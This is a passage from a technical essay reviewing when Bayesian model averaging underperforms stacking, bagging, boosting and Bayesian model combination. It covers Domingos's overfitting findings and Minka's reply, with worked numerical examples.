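| six squares and products | six, with four terms each | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| X₁ to X₄ | every subset of the four | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| X₁ to X₄ and the product X₁X₂ | every subset of the four | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| X₁ to X₄ and the square of X₁ | every subset of the four | 1.61 | 1.58 |

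With the short, hand-built lists, this version of stacking beat BMA in all eleven comparisons where the truth was off the list, sometimes by a large margin and sometimes by only a few percent. Picking the best of the four versions each time, as Clarke often does, makes stacking's lead larger, but an analyst wouldn't know in advance which version to pick.

The last three rows are more favorable to BMA. A list of every subset is large enough that some model on it is usually close to the truth, and there the two methods nearly tie. Clarke studied this case further by rescaling the extra term to vary as much as the others. BMA did best on average when the extra term was a square or a product. When it was a signed square root, the result depended on the size of the term's coefficient. A cruder version of stacking had 2.44 times BMA's risk in the tenth of cases with the smallest coefficients, and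 0.71 times BMA's risk in the tenth with the largest.

Clarke explains the reversal by pointing out that the argument for BMA's optimality assumes the true model is on the list. When it isn't, BMA loses its guarantee, and its faster convergence can become a handicap. Clarke stresses that the examples are narrow, with moderate sample sizes and similar spreads for the noise, coefficients and variables. Clarke advises starting with a varied list and stacking, using the results to build a tighter list near the truth, and switching to BMA once the remaining error is small.

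### When averaging beats bagging and boosting

Machine-learning researchers more often combine models by *bagging*, which trains copies of a model on random resamples of the data and gives each an equal vote, or by *boosting*, which trains models in sequence and concentrates each one on the cases that earlier ones got wrong. Davidson and Fan argue in *When Efficient Model Averaging Out-Performs Boosting and Bagging* that both methods can build a predictor too complicated for the data to support. Data that can't single out one decision tree give little guidance on how to build something more elaborate out of many trees.

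They ran three tests comparing two kinds of averaging with bagging and boosting. One kind grows trees by choosing the questions at random and uses the data only to estimate the probabilities at the ends of the branches. The other fits a simple probability model to the data, generates new data sets from it, and trains a tree on each. Both average the trees' predicted probabilities. In the first two tests, each averaging method used 30 trees, while bagging and boosting each used 100. In the third, they ran every method with 100, 250 and 500 trees.

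The first test gave 20% of the training cases the wrong label. On a data set about wines, the two averaging methods had error rates of 26.4% and 26.7%, against 34.3% for bagging and 38.2% for boosting. Averaging did best on all five data sets. It also did best when the training data were unrepresentative. In one such test, the methods had to distinguish posts in a Middle East newsgroup from posts in an electronics one. They trained on earlier posts and were tested on later ones. The averaging methods had error rates of 7.2% and 7.4%, against 14.4% for bagging and 11.7% for boosting. In a third test, with 6 to 19 categories, both averaging methods beat bagging and boosting on three of four data sets.

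Davidson and Fan chose these conditions because they expected high uncertainty about which model was best. They say this is why their results differ from earlier ones, such as Pedro Domingos's finding that Bayesian averaging overfits. But neither of their methods calculates posterior weights. Each tree counts equally, and they present the result as an efficient approximation to Bayesian averaging. The experiments are good evidence for averaging probabilities over many models when data are poor, but much weaker evidence for weighting each model by its posterior probability.

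### A justification that needs no true model

The defence that still holds under misspecification comes from Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*. They treat the weights as beliefs about which model has the smallest expected loss, rather than which is true. If the loss is the negative log score, that model is the one closest to the truth in KL divergence, and we can have beliefs about which model is closest even when every model is wrong.

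Their derivation leads to the trade-off described earlier, between average log loss on the data and KL divergence from the prior weights. They also give a reason for those two terms. They require that beliefs after seeing two batches of data be the same whether we update on both at once or one after the other, and they prove that, under this requirement, KL divergence is the only acceptable penalty for moving away from the prior.

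The trade-off also yields a guarantee about forecasts. Its minimum value equals BMA's own total log loss, counting every forecast it made along the way. Putting all the weight on one model $j$ can't do better than the minimum, so

$$-\log \sum_k p(M_k)\, p(y \mid M_k) \;\le\; -\log p(y \mid M_j) + \log \frac{1}{p(M_j)} .$$

BMA's total score is therefore never lower than any listed model's by more than the logarithm of one over that model's prior weight, whatever process produced the data. In the example of the fair coin and two biased models, BMA with equal priors scores 0.7 nats below the 0.45 model after 1,000 balanced tosses. Committing to the 0.6 model at the start would give a score 15.4 nats below the 0.45 model.

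This is a defence of BMA as a safe way to choose among models. It doesn't show that BMA does as well as a blend of them, because the comparison is only with single models. A forecaster who ignored the data and kept equal weights on the two coin models would have forecast 0.525 every time and scored about 4.5 nats better than BMA.

It also doesn't justify the usual reading of the weights. Bissiri and colleagues write that when the analyst knows every model is wrong, the conventional update of model probabilities "breaks down in that nothing has any interpretation". On their account, a weight of 0.9 would express a belief that the model is the closest one listed. Even then, the number depends on how much the loss counts relative to the prior. Halving every log loss satisfies the same consistency requirement, but in the coin example it would double the expected number of tosses needed to reach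 99-to-1 odds, from 299 to 598. Jewson reports that statisticians often reduce the loss this way to guard against overconfidence when a model is misspecified.

### The objection about vague priors

The optimality argument also assumes the right prior on the parameters within each model, and critics think BMA is most fragile here. In Yao's one-parameter example, a wider prior cut the marginal likelihood sharply but barely changed the model's predictions. The effect multiplies with more parameters, so making every prior ten times wider in a ten-parameter model divides the marginal likelihood by about ten billion. As the priors become infinitely wide, the model's weight falls to zero, however well it fits.

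One reply is that a model with a wide prior deserves the penalty because it made a worse forecast. Suppose observations vary around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean has a normal prior centred on zero. If the prior's standard deviation is 1,000, the model predicts that the first observation will probably be hundreds away from zero. If that observation is zero, a version of the model with a prior standard deviation of 10 gave it about 99.5 times as much probability density. The two versions forecast almost identically from the second observation on, so nearly all of the penalty comes from a single bad forecast, which the analyst formally made by choosing the wide prior.

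I find this reply convincing only when the width was a considered judgement.

Many analysts choose a wide prior to avoid taking a position, and the penalty then reflects a convention. In their reply to commentators, Hoeting and colleagues advise making the prior wide enough to be nearly flat over the values the data support, and not much wider. One standard prior carries as much information as a single observation and leads to the Bayesian information criterion. Critics object that it is still too wide and favours simple models too much. Hoeting and colleagues accept that it is conservative but argue that this makes it a useful baseline, since an effect that survives such a prior has solid support. Another option is to estimate the prior's width from the data, and they cite work in which this performed well for linear regression.

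These remedies reduce the problem, but the weights still depend on the prior. The remedies matter most in small samples, where the body-fat example showed the clearest gain from averaging.

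## Domingos's finding that Bayesian averaging overfits

Many standard test problems in machine learning have few examples and a huge number of candidate models that fit them about equally well. If averaging helps most when data are scarce, it should suit these problems. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist finishing a doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, tried BMA on such problems in the late 1990s, and it did badly. He accepted that BMA is optimal when the list of models and the prior are right, but he came to reject a common belief that averaging protects against *overfitting*, which happens when a method fits accidental features of its data and so predicts new cases worse.

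### A simple vote that did better

Domingos ran into the problem while trying to speed up RISE, a program he built that learns if-then rules for sorting examples into categories (*A Unified Approach to Concept Learning*, 1997). RISE was slow on large databases, so he tried *partitioning*, in which he split the training examples at random into parts of about 100, learned a rule set from each part, and let the rule sets vote on new cases. One version weighted each vote by the estimated accuracy of the rule behind it, and another used BMA weights. The accuracy-weighted vote did consistently better, so he kept it.

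On some databases the vote even beat a single rule set learned from all the data. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 86.4% on credit applications and from 71.6% to 74.4% on a noisy diabetes database. But on chess endgames, where the data have almost no noise, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 94.5%.

The comparison with BMA was not quite fair, though. Bayes's theorem compares how well different models predict the same data. Here each rule set got its weight from its own part of the training data, so it could gain weight just because that part contained easy examples.

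In *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction*, Domingos (1997) looked for the cause using four tasks. Two of them combined models that a learning program had already produced: rule sets learned from different subsets of the data, and separate rules that all applied to the same new case. BMA was less accurate than simpler methods in both.

In the other two tasks, BMA averaged over every possible rule of a given form, so a poor sample of models could not explain the results. One task was to find technical trading rules, which use a currency's past prices to decide when to buy or sell it. The other was to learn concepts defined by several conditions that must all hold. BMA typically gave the same result as the single rule that fitted the data best.

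Most rules, and often all but one, had too little weight to affect the outcome, even when their accuracy was close to the leading rule's. This is surprising because the data were very noisy and the samples were small or medium-sized, which should have kept the weights spread over many rules. Domingos concluded that combining models works mainly by reducing variance, the part of a model's error that comes from chance features of its training set. Averaging many models cancels some of this error, but BMA was effectively averaging very few.

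### What one more correct answer is worth

The likelihood explains why the weights are so uneven. As Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011), in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, explain, people who apply BMA to classifiers (models that assign each example to a category) commonly assume *uniform class noise*. On this assumption, one classifier is exactly right, but something corrupts each label in the data with probability $\varepsilon$. The true classifier's prediction then matches the recorded label with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and each of its apparent mistakes is really a corrupted label. If a classifier gets $r$ of $n$ examples right, its likelihood is

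$$(1-\varepsilon)^{r}\,\varepsilon^{\,n-r} .$$

With equal priors and the same noise rate for both, the ratio between two classifiers' weights is

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{r_1 - r_2} .$$

At a noise rate of 5%, getting one more answer right than a rival multiplies a classifier's weight relative to that rival's by 0.95/0.05 = 19. The next table gives the ratio for other noise rates and larger leads.

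| Noise rate | One more correct | Three more correct | Ten more correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 6,859 | 6 trillion |
| 20% | 4 | 64 | 1 million |
| 40% | 1.5 | 3.4 | 58 |
| 45% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 7.4 |

The ratio depends on how many more examples one classifier gets right than the other, not on the total number of examples, so a fixed gap in percentage accuracy matters more as the data grow. At 5% noise, the ratio in favor of a classifier that is right 95% of the time over one that is right 94% of the time is 19 to 1 after 100 examples and 6 trillion to 1 after 1,000.

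In practice nobody knows the noise rate, and one common shortcut is to use each classifier's own error rate. Monteith and colleagues work through the case of 95 and 94 correct answers out of 100:

$$0.95^{95} \times 0.05^{5} \approx 2.39 \times 10^{-9}, \qquad 0.94^{94} \times 0.06^{6} \approx 1.39 \times 10^{-10} .$$

The first classifier gets about 17 times the weight of the second, rather than 19, because the second now has the noise rate that fits it best.

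A proper marginal likelihood would average over the possible noise rates, but that hardly helps. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods is 95/6, or about 16 to 1.

With weights like these, adding models to the list makes little difference. Suppose ten classifiers get 95, 94, 93 and so on down to 86 examples right, and the noise rate is 5%. The best one gets about 94.7% of the weight and the second-best about 5%. A common measure of how many models an average effectively uses is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1.1, compared with 10 for an equal vote.

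The factor of 19 is correct if noise corrupts each label independently and one of the classifiers is otherwise perfect. Real data rarely meet either condition. A rule set might misclassify ten patients because it lacks one rule about their disease, and the formula would count that one omission as ten independent errors.

### Whether bagging is a form of Bayesian averaging

Bagging gives every model the same vote, however well it fits, but it often works. Domingos, in *Why Does Bagging Work?* (1997), asked whether this success had anything to do with BMA. The experiments used 26 public databases and C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, with an add-on that turns the trees into rules. Each bagged model learned from a resample the same size as the original training set, drawn with replacement, so on average it contained about 63% of the original examples, some of them more than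 once. Bagging reduced the error in 19 of the 26 databases, by 4% on average.

Domingos tested two explanations. The first was that bagging approximates BMA. A sensible learning program tends to produce models with high posterior probability, so a vote among 25 of them might come closer to the full Bayesian average than any single model. But bagging gives every model an equal vote, which BMA normally would not.

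If bagging's equal weights are just a crude shortcut, posterior weights should improve the results. Domingos kept the bagged models, gave them equal priors and weighted them by their likelihoods. He tried two likelihoods, one with uniform class noise and one with a separate noise level for each region into which a model divides the examples. With each, he had the models cast either whole votes or votes split according to their class probabilities. All four combinations did worse than plain bagging, both on average and on a large majority of the databases (19 of the 26, in the case the paper cites). Uniform noise with whole votes did best of the four, and repeating that test with 10, 50 and 100 models gave similar results.

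The region-by-region likelihood is a poor test of BMA. It sets the probability of a label to the share of training examples in the region that have that label, so a tree with a separate region for every example would give every training label probability 1. This uses the best-fitting parameter values instead of averaging over possible values, which would penalise flexible models. The uniform noise model avoids most of this problem because its only adjustable number is the noise rate, but BMA with uniform noise still did worse than equal votes.

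Alternatively, equal votes could be exactly right under some unusual prior. Since the likelihood falls exponentially with the number of training errors, that prior would have to rise exponentially with them. Using that prior would mean assuming that models which fit the training data better predict new data worse. Domingos checked this by comparing each model's error on the examples in its resample with its error on the ones left out. The models almost always did better on the examples they had learned from, which is a sign of overfitting. But models that fitted better usually predicted better too. The two error rates were positively correlated in all but four of the 26 databases, and the correlation was above 0.5 in half of those.

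This rules out the strange prior, but accuracy on the training data may still be only a weak guide to accuracy on new data, in which case the best weights would be only slightly unequal. That would be consistent with both a positive correlation and the failure of the posterior weights, which treat small differences in training accuracy as very strong evidence.

Domingos's second explanation was that bagging changes the space of models. C4.5 is biased toward simple trees and rule sets, and a vote among many of them can form more complicated boundaries between categories than C4.5 normally produces. If this bias is too strong for a given problem, bagging corrects it.

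Testing this requires a measure of how complicated a bagged vote is. Domingos generated a large number of random examples, labelled them with the bagged vote, and trained C4.5 on them to get a single rule set that roughly copied the vote's behaviour. One could instead combine the trees by grafting a copy of the second onto every leaf of the first, then the third onto every leaf of the result, and so on, but the combined tree grows exponentially with the number of trees.

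Domingos found that bagging improved on the ordinary rule set in 22 databases. The copy also improved on it in 18 of them, and on average kept about 60% of bagging's error reduction. The copy was always more complex than the ordinary rule set, typically by a factor of two to six. When Domingos varied the amount of pruning and the number of random examples, error tended to fall as complexity rose.

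The copying experiment shows that C4.5 was missing better, more complicated rule sets. It doesn't by itself show that bagging differs from BMA, since one could also copy a BMA forecast into a single rule set, and an average over simple models can itself be complicated. The stronger evidence against the first explanation is that posterior weights made bagging worse. Domingos concludes, with appropriate caution, that bagging is unlikely to work by approximating BMA and plausibly works at least partly by correcting too strong a preference for simplicity.

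### The charge of overfitting

Domingos (2000), in *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, compared BMA with bagging and partitioning as ways to combine rule sets. BMA had consistently higher error rates, which Domingos attributed to a "marked tendency to overfit".

Conference slides by Monteith and colleagues reproduce accuracy figures from the study for 26 data sets. The average error was 21.3% for bagging, 23.5% for BMA and 23.1% for a single learner. Bagging beat BMA on 19 data sets, lost on five and tied on two. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. On breast cancer, bagging was 70.3% accurate and BMA 62.9%, and on sonar signals they were 80.3% and 72.7% accurate. BMA's largest win was on lung cancer, where it was 55.8% accurate and bagging 45.0%.

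The comparison with the single learner is more damaging to BMA, because averaging is supposed to improve on using one model, and BMA did worse on 15 of the 26 data sets. If the averaged models came from resamples, as in the bagging paper, each learned from only about 63% of the distinct examples, while the single learner had all of them. If nearly all the weight then goes to one model, BMA amounts to using a single model trained on less data, which would explain the worse results.

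The margins are modest. Monteith and colleagues later repeated the comparison and found these 26 data sets too few to establish significant differences in average accuracy, so they added 24 more.

### How luck gets into the weights

Domingos argues that BMA overfits because the model with the best score owes part of its lead to luck, and the likelihood turns that lead into an enormous weight. Suppose two classifiers are equally good at a task with two categories, and they disagree on nine of 100 training examples. On each of those nine, exactly one classifier is right, and chance decides which. Because nine is odd, one must finish ahead. At a 5% noise rate, the leader's weight is at least 19 times the other's, and about half the time it is at least 6,859 times the other's.

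Luck matters more when there are more models to choose from, as in the currency-trading task. Suppose 100 trading rules have no predictive value and their successes are independent. Over 1,000 days, each is right about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16, but the best of the 100 will typically be right about 540 times. Suppose also that the analyst assumes a true rule would be right on 55% of days, a noise rate of 45%. The best rule then gets (0.55/0.45)^40, or about 3,000 times the weight of a rule with 500 successes, and a handful of lucky rules will hold most of the total weight. Over the next 1,000 days, those rules will be right about half the time, like all the others. An equal average of the 100 rules would usually have forecast a probability close to 50%, which is correct.

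Domingos's complaint is about samples in which many models have similar scores and noise still determines their order. The weights can be extremely uneven long before that order is reliable. In the long run, by contrast, weight drifts towards the least wrong model because that model is more accurate.

A Bayesian can reply that the list of models was at fault because, in the trading example, it left out the true process, a coin flip. Suppose the analyst gives half the prior weight to "no rule works" and spreads the other half evenly over the 100 rules. This prior accounts for the number of rules tried, since each rule starts with 1/100 of the coin flip's weight. The best rule's 540 successes are about 20 times as probable if the rule is true as if every day is a coin flip, so it ends up with only about a fifth of the coin flip's weight.

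The reply works for the trading example because the missing hypothesis is easy to write down. On most of Domingos's databases, nobody can state the true process, and the rule sets have some predictive value but are each wrong in different ways. The best forecast may then be a blend of many rule sets, which is not one of the options BMA weighs. Minka's reply to Domingos starts from this point.

Domingos instead concluded from the problem that judging a model requires knowing how the learning program found it. *Process-Oriented Estimation of Generalization Error* argues that the two usual safeguards against overfitting, testing on separate data and penalising complexity, have serious limits unless the analyst also accounts for the search. *Beyond Occam's Razor* similarly criticises methods that prefer simple models for assuming, in effect, that the program has searched every possible model.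 A program that stops after examining ten models has far fewer chances to find one that scores well by luck than a program that examines ten thousand, even if their best models have the same score and complexity.

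## Minka's reply that averaging is a form of selection

The computer scientist Thomas Minka answered Domingos in a two-page note. Microsoft Research lists its publication date as July 2000, but the copy now online is dated December 2002, so authors cite it under both years.

Minka replies that Domingos should have expected BMA to do badly, because it isn't a method for combining models. It is the correct way to predict the next observation if exactly one hypothesis generated all the data. Under that assumption, BMA spreads weight over several hypotheses only because there isn't yet enough data to distinguish them. Minka compares this to estimating the mean of a normal distribution, where the posterior narrows around the sample average as data come in. The spread of that posterior represents uncertainty about a single number. The weights in BMA likewise represent uncertainty about which hypothesis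 generated the data, which is why it is called "soft model selection".

### A sum of products and a product of sums

The difference between selecting and combining shows up in the formulas. Take models with no free parameters and give model $k$ the weight $w_k$. BMA calculates the probability of the whole data set under each model, and then averages:

$$\sum_k w_k \prod_i p(y_i \mid M_k) .$$

A combination averages the models' probabilities for each observation, and then multiplies the averages together:

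$$\prod_i \sum_k w_k\, p(y_i \mid M_k) .$$

Minka writes out only the BMA rule. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025) compare it with stacking in *Bayesian Ensembling*. Stacking chooses the weights that maximise the logarithm of the second formula on held-out data.

With one observation the two formulas are identical. With two observations and two models, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the probabilities that model A gives to the observations, $b_1$ and $b_2$ those that model B gives, and $w$ the weight on A. The BMA formula becomes

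$$w\,a_1 a_2 + (1-w)\,b_1 b_2 ,$$

while the combination becomes

$$\bigl[w a_1 + (1-w) b_1\bigr]\bigl[w a_2 + (1-w) b_2\bigr] = w^2 a_1 a_2 + w(1-w)\,a_1 b_2 + w(1-w)\,b_1 a_2 + (1-w)^2\, b_1 b_2 .$$

The two middle terms cover the cases in which one model produced the first observation and the other produced the second. BMA has no such terms because it assumes that a single model produced both.

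Suppose model A assigns probability 0.9 to a train being late, model B assigns 0.1, and each model has weight 0.5. The train is late on the first day and on time on the second.

| Model behind day 1 (late) | Model behind day 2 (on time) | Probability of both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| A | B | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| B | A | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| B | B | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

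BMA averages only the A–A and B–B rows and gets 0.09. The combination averages all four rows and gets 0.25, the same as a model that puts the chance of lateness at one half every day.

The gap widens with more data. Suppose the train is late on half of all days, at random. Each late day multiplies the BMA odds for model A by nine, and each punctual day divides them by nine. If 55 of the first 100 days are late, which is an ordinary result, the odds for A are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1. BMA then forecasts a 90% chance of lateness, while the equal blend still forecasts 50%, the true rate.

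Waxman and colleagues show that stacking with a stream of data is mathematically the same as a problem in investing. Each model is a stock, and the probability it gives to an observation is the factor by which the stock grows that day. Fixed blending weights correspond to an investor who trades every day to keep the same share of wealth in each stock. BMA corresponds to an investor who divides the money on the first day and never trades again, so a stock that grows a little faster than the others eventually makes up nearly the whole portfolio.

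A weight therefore means something different in each formula. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2023) explain in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* that a BMA weight is the probability that a model generated the data set, whereas a stacking weight estimates the probability that a new data point comes from that model. A stacking weight of 0.5 can therefore be correct however much data there is, while a BMA weight of 0.5 normally means that the data don't yet show which model generated them.

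### The three circles

Minka's example is a classification problem with three overlapping circles. A point's true label is "o" if it lies inside at least two of the circles, and "x" otherwise. Each circle is a hypothesis that labels every point inside it "o" and every point outside it "x".

An equal vote among the three circles is always right, because a point is labelled "o" when at least two of them vote for "o". Any single circle mislabels points in two places, shown here for the topmost circle.

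| Position of the point | True label | Topmost circle alone | Equal vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all three circles | o | o | o |
| In the topmost and one other | o | o | o |
| In the other two only | o | **x** | o |
| In the topmost only | x | **o** | x |
| In one of the others only | x | x | x |
| In none | x | x | x |

The circles are placed slightly asymmetrically, and the topmost one is the most homogeneous, so it is the most likely of the three to have generated the data. BMA therefore shifts its weight to that circle and away from the vote that would have been perfect. Minka plots BMA's accuracy on a fixed set of test points and shows that it falls as the training set grows to 100 examples.

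A simplified version shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each circle is wrong on 20% of points, and the analyst uses the uniform-noise likelihood with a noise rate of 20%, so one more correct answer multiplies a circle's weight by four. The vote is perfect as long as no circle has more than half the total weight, because any two can then outvote the third. But once one circle is one correct answer ahead of both others, it has at least four times the weight of each, and so at least two-thirds of the total, and it decides every label by itself. The vote therefore stays perfect only while at least two circles are tied for the most correct answers.

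| Training examples | Average accuracy of BMA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | about 82% |

The limit is 80%, the accuracy of a single circle. Ignoring the training data and giving each circle an equal vote would produce no errors.

Minka adds that BMA will eventually put all its weight on the better hypothesis even when the two are almost equally good, with error rates of 20% and 19.99%. This would take a very long time, though, because the better circle gains only one correct answer per 10,000 examples on average. No two circles are ever wrong about the same point, so these two disagree on about 40% of the examples, which makes the lead very noisy. After a million examples, the better circle is ahead by 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 630. The average lead doesn't reach the standard deviation until around 40 million examples.

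The weights become decisive sooner than that. A lead of ten correct answers for either circle makes the odds about a million to one in its favor. So for most of that time BMA will put nearly all its weight on one circle, and it will often be the worse one. This complicates Minka's statement that the weights only reflect "a statistical inability to distinguish the hypothesis". The statement holds if one circle is the true rule and independent noise explains all its mistakes. Here no circle is the true rule, so the weights can strongly favor one circle before there is enough data to tell which is better.

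Minka concludes that Bayesians can still combine models, but should include the combinations among their hypotheses. If the hypotheses are weighted blends of the circles, Bayesian averaging converges to the equal vote. The product-of-sums formula shows why. At points where one circle is wrong, an equal blend gives the true label a probability of (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6, and at all other points 0.8. A single circle gives 0.2 where it is wrong and 0.8 elsewhere. With the error rates above, the blend's log-likelihood is about 0.105 nats per example higher than any single circle's, so after 100 examples its likelihood is typically about 35,000 times as high.

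### Where Minka and Domingos disagree

Minka and Domingos agree about most of the facts. Domingos had already found in his work on rule induction that the weights concentrate on one model, and Minka takes the idea that combining models enriches the hypothesis space from Domingos's paper on bagging. In a later overview of machine learning for *Communications of the ACM*, Domingos (2012) warned readers not to confuse ensembles with BMA. He wrote that ensembles change the hypothesis space, for example from single decision trees to linear combinations of trees, while BMA keeps the original space and in effect picks one classifier from it. Later work often cites the two together. For example, the thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) repeats Minka's account of the weights and then cites Domingos for BMA's poor predictions.

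Minka and Domingos disagree about what is to blame for this. Minka thinks the only flaw is the belief that BMA is an algorithm for model combination. Domingos concluded in 2012 that BMA is "seldom worth the trouble". An answer in *Do Bayesians like Bayesian model averaging*, a LessWrong forum discussion, partly supports Minka. If the true model is on the list, it is the best one to use for any purpose, so it is sensible to shift weight towards it. If all the models are grossly inadequate, the best weights depend on what the forecast is for, which posterior probabilities don't take into account.

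Minka seems right about the theory. If a calculation assumes that exactly one model is true, poor forecasts when none is true don't make the calculation defective. But this does little to help someone with a real database and a list of imperfect rule sets, who can't make the assumption true and can't tell from the weights that it is false. Domingos's practical advice still applies to them.

Domingos and Minka also explain the bad results differently. Domingos blamed overfitting to luck in the training data, while Minka blames a mismatch between BMA's assumption and the problem. The two explanations imply different results for larger samples. If some models really are better than others, luck should matter less as the data grow, but the error from ignoring a good blend remains. In the circle problem that error even grows, because BMA starts with a blend and then shifts its weight to one model.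 A single accuracy figure for each database can't separate the two explanations. Both can also apply at once. With the nearly equal circles, luck determines which circle gets most of the weight, and the mismatch makes relying on one circle less accurate than blending them.

### How much the reply explains

Minka says only that mismatch "may be to blame" for all of Domingos's results, and the note doesn't reanalyse any of Domingos's databases. The circle example proves that mismatch can make BMA worse than an equal vote. Monteith and colleagues later tested whether it did so on data such as the breast cancer and sonar databases. Minka also objects that the benchmarks measure how robust an algorithm is to the vagaries of real data, not how well it exploits the assumptions behind it. This is a fair objection to using the benchmarks as evidence against Bayesian theory, but a weaker one to using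 them to choose a method, since robustness to real data is what most users need.

Minka is less careful about bagging. He treats Domingos as having shown that model combination works by enriching the space of hypotheses, but Domingos drew that conclusion only tentatively and allowed that bagging might just redistribute probability within the existing space. In 2012, Domingos credited bagging's success to lower variance. The circle example can't illustrate that benefit, because the circles are fixed in advance and have no variance to reduce.

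It also matters that Minka's circles are fixed. The University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *Ensembles and model combination* reject both BMA and bagging as ways to build complex models from simpler ones. If a model is too simple and the data are plentiful, every resample gives nearly the same fit, so the average is close to any one of them. Suppose the analyst could move Minka's three circles and fitted each one to its own resample of a growing data set. If there were a single best-fitting circle, all three would move towards it, and their vote would lose its advantage. Decision trees differ in practice because small changes in the data can produce very different trees, so a vote among them can stay richer than any one tree at ordinary sample sizes.

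The same issue arises with *deep ensembles*, in which a researcher trains one neural network several times from different random starting points and averages the results. Some people have cited Minka's note to argue that these ensembles combine models and so are not Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, accept the note's argument but reject this use of it. They argue that a deep ensemble doesn't enrich the space of hypotheses, because its members are all settings of the same network's parameters, and that these members collapse onto one solution as the data narrow the posterior, just as BMA does. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) treats deep ensembles as a good approximation to BMA, often better than methods that explore only one region of the parameter space. If that is right, an equally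 weighted average is a combination in Minka's sense only if its members stay different as the data grow.

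## The case for weighting combinations of models

Minka advised Bayesians who want to combine models to treat the combinations themselves as hypotheses. Monteith and colleagues tried this and called it *Bayesian model combination* (BMC). Stacking does not use posterior probabilities. Some statisticians prefer to build one larger model instead of listing separate ones.

### Averaging over 59,049 blends

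BMC applies BMA's rule to a list of blends instead of single models. Monteith and colleagues started with ten decision trees, each trained on a resample of the data, as in bagging. They gave each tree a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, then rescaled the ten weights to add up to one. Using every combination of raw weights gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 blends, all with the same prior probability. They again assumed uniform class noise, but now calculated the likelihood from the number of training examples the whole blend classified correctly.

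The BMA they compared it with used the same ten trees and likelihood, so the two methods differed only in whether the hypotheses were blends or single trees. Bagging gave those ten trees equal weight. The tests covered 50 data sets, including the 26 that Domingos had used. They also ranked the five methods on each data set and averaged the ranks. A gap in average rank had to exceed 0.87 to be significant at the 95% level.

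| Method | Mean accuracy | Average rank behind BMC | Average rank behind the second version of BMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 82.37% | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| BMA | 81.64% | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| Bagging | 82.79% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Boosting | 83.62% | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| BMC | 83.93% | – | – |
| BMC, second version | 84.02% | – | – |

The first version of BMC clearly beat only two of the four methods it was compared with, BMA and the single tree. The second version samples blends at random and, after every three, shifts the sampling towards the most probable of them. Monteith and colleagues count its lead over bagging as significant too, although the gap equals the significance threshold to two decimal places. Neither version clearly beat boosting. Their tests therefore don't fully support their conclusion that even simple BMC outperforms bagging and boosting.

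The result against BMA is firmer. The first version of BMC was more accurate than BMA on 33 data sets, less accurate on 12 and tied on five. The average gap is less reliable, because more than half of it comes from three data sets. On one of them, a yeast protein data set, BMC was right 60.2% of the time and BMA 31.2%. The same three data sets account for nearly two-thirds of BMA's deficit against bagging. Bagging and BMA tied on the sonar data, where Domingos had found bagging more than seven points ahead.

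With weights of 1, 2 and 3, even the most lopsided blend gives any one tree only 3/12, or 25%, of the total, so the first version of BMC can't put all the weight on a single tree. Some of its advantage over BMA may come from ruling out extreme weights rather than from finding a particularly good blend. Bagging rules them out even more strictly, and BMC's lead over bagging was small.

Monteith and colleagues also built a problem to suit BMA. They used a type of neural network whose layers each divide the input space into tiles, and treated the layers as separate models. The target switched from −1 to 1 at a line that matched a tile edge in one layer, so that layer could represent the target exactly by itself. As Minka's account predicts, BMA did better than bagging on this problem (an error of 0.006 versus 0.071) but worse on a wavy surface that no single layer could reproduce (0.270 versus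 0.109).

### Choosing weights by their forecasts

BMC still needs a prior over blends and a likelihood. Stacking needs neither for its weights. In the version that Yao and colleagues recommend, each model predicts every observation after learning from all the others. Let $f_{ik}$ be the probability that model $k$ gives to observation $i$ in this way. The stacking weights are the non-negative numbers, adding up to one, that maximise

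$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\bigl(w_1 f_{i1} + w_2 f_{i2} + \dots + w_K f_{iK}\bigr) .$$

The chosen weights give the blended predictions the highest log score. Leaving out the observation being predicted matters because a flexible model could otherwise gain weight by memorising it.

Leave-one-out scoring also removes most of BMA's sensitivity to vague priors. Each prediction is based on the other $n-1$ observations, so widening an already flat prior hardly changes the score.

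The fair coin example, with two wrong models that put the probability of heads at 0.45 and 0.6, shows the difference from BMA. These models have no parameters to fit, so leaving out a toss doesn't change their forecasts. A blend with weight $w$ on the 0.45 model forecasts heads with probability $0.6 - 0.15w$, and the log score is highest when this equals the observed share of heads. If half the tosses are heads, $w = 2/3$, and the blend forecasts 2/3 × 0.45 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.5, the coin's true probability. BMA's forecast instead approaches 0.45 as the number of tosses grows.

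For models with parameters, refitting each one $n$ times would be slow, so Yao and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Fit each model once to all the data, and draw many parameter values from its posterior.
2. To imitate leaving out observation $i$, give each draw a weight of one divided by the likelihood of $y_i$ under that draw. This cancels the influence of $y_i$ on the fit.
3. A few draws can get enormous weights, so fit a smooth curve (a generalised Pareto distribution) to the largest 20% and replace those weights with values from the curve.
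4. Use the smoothed weights to average the probability that the draws give to $y_i$. If the curve's tail is too heavy, refit the model without $y_i$ instead.
5. Find the model weights that maximise the average log score.

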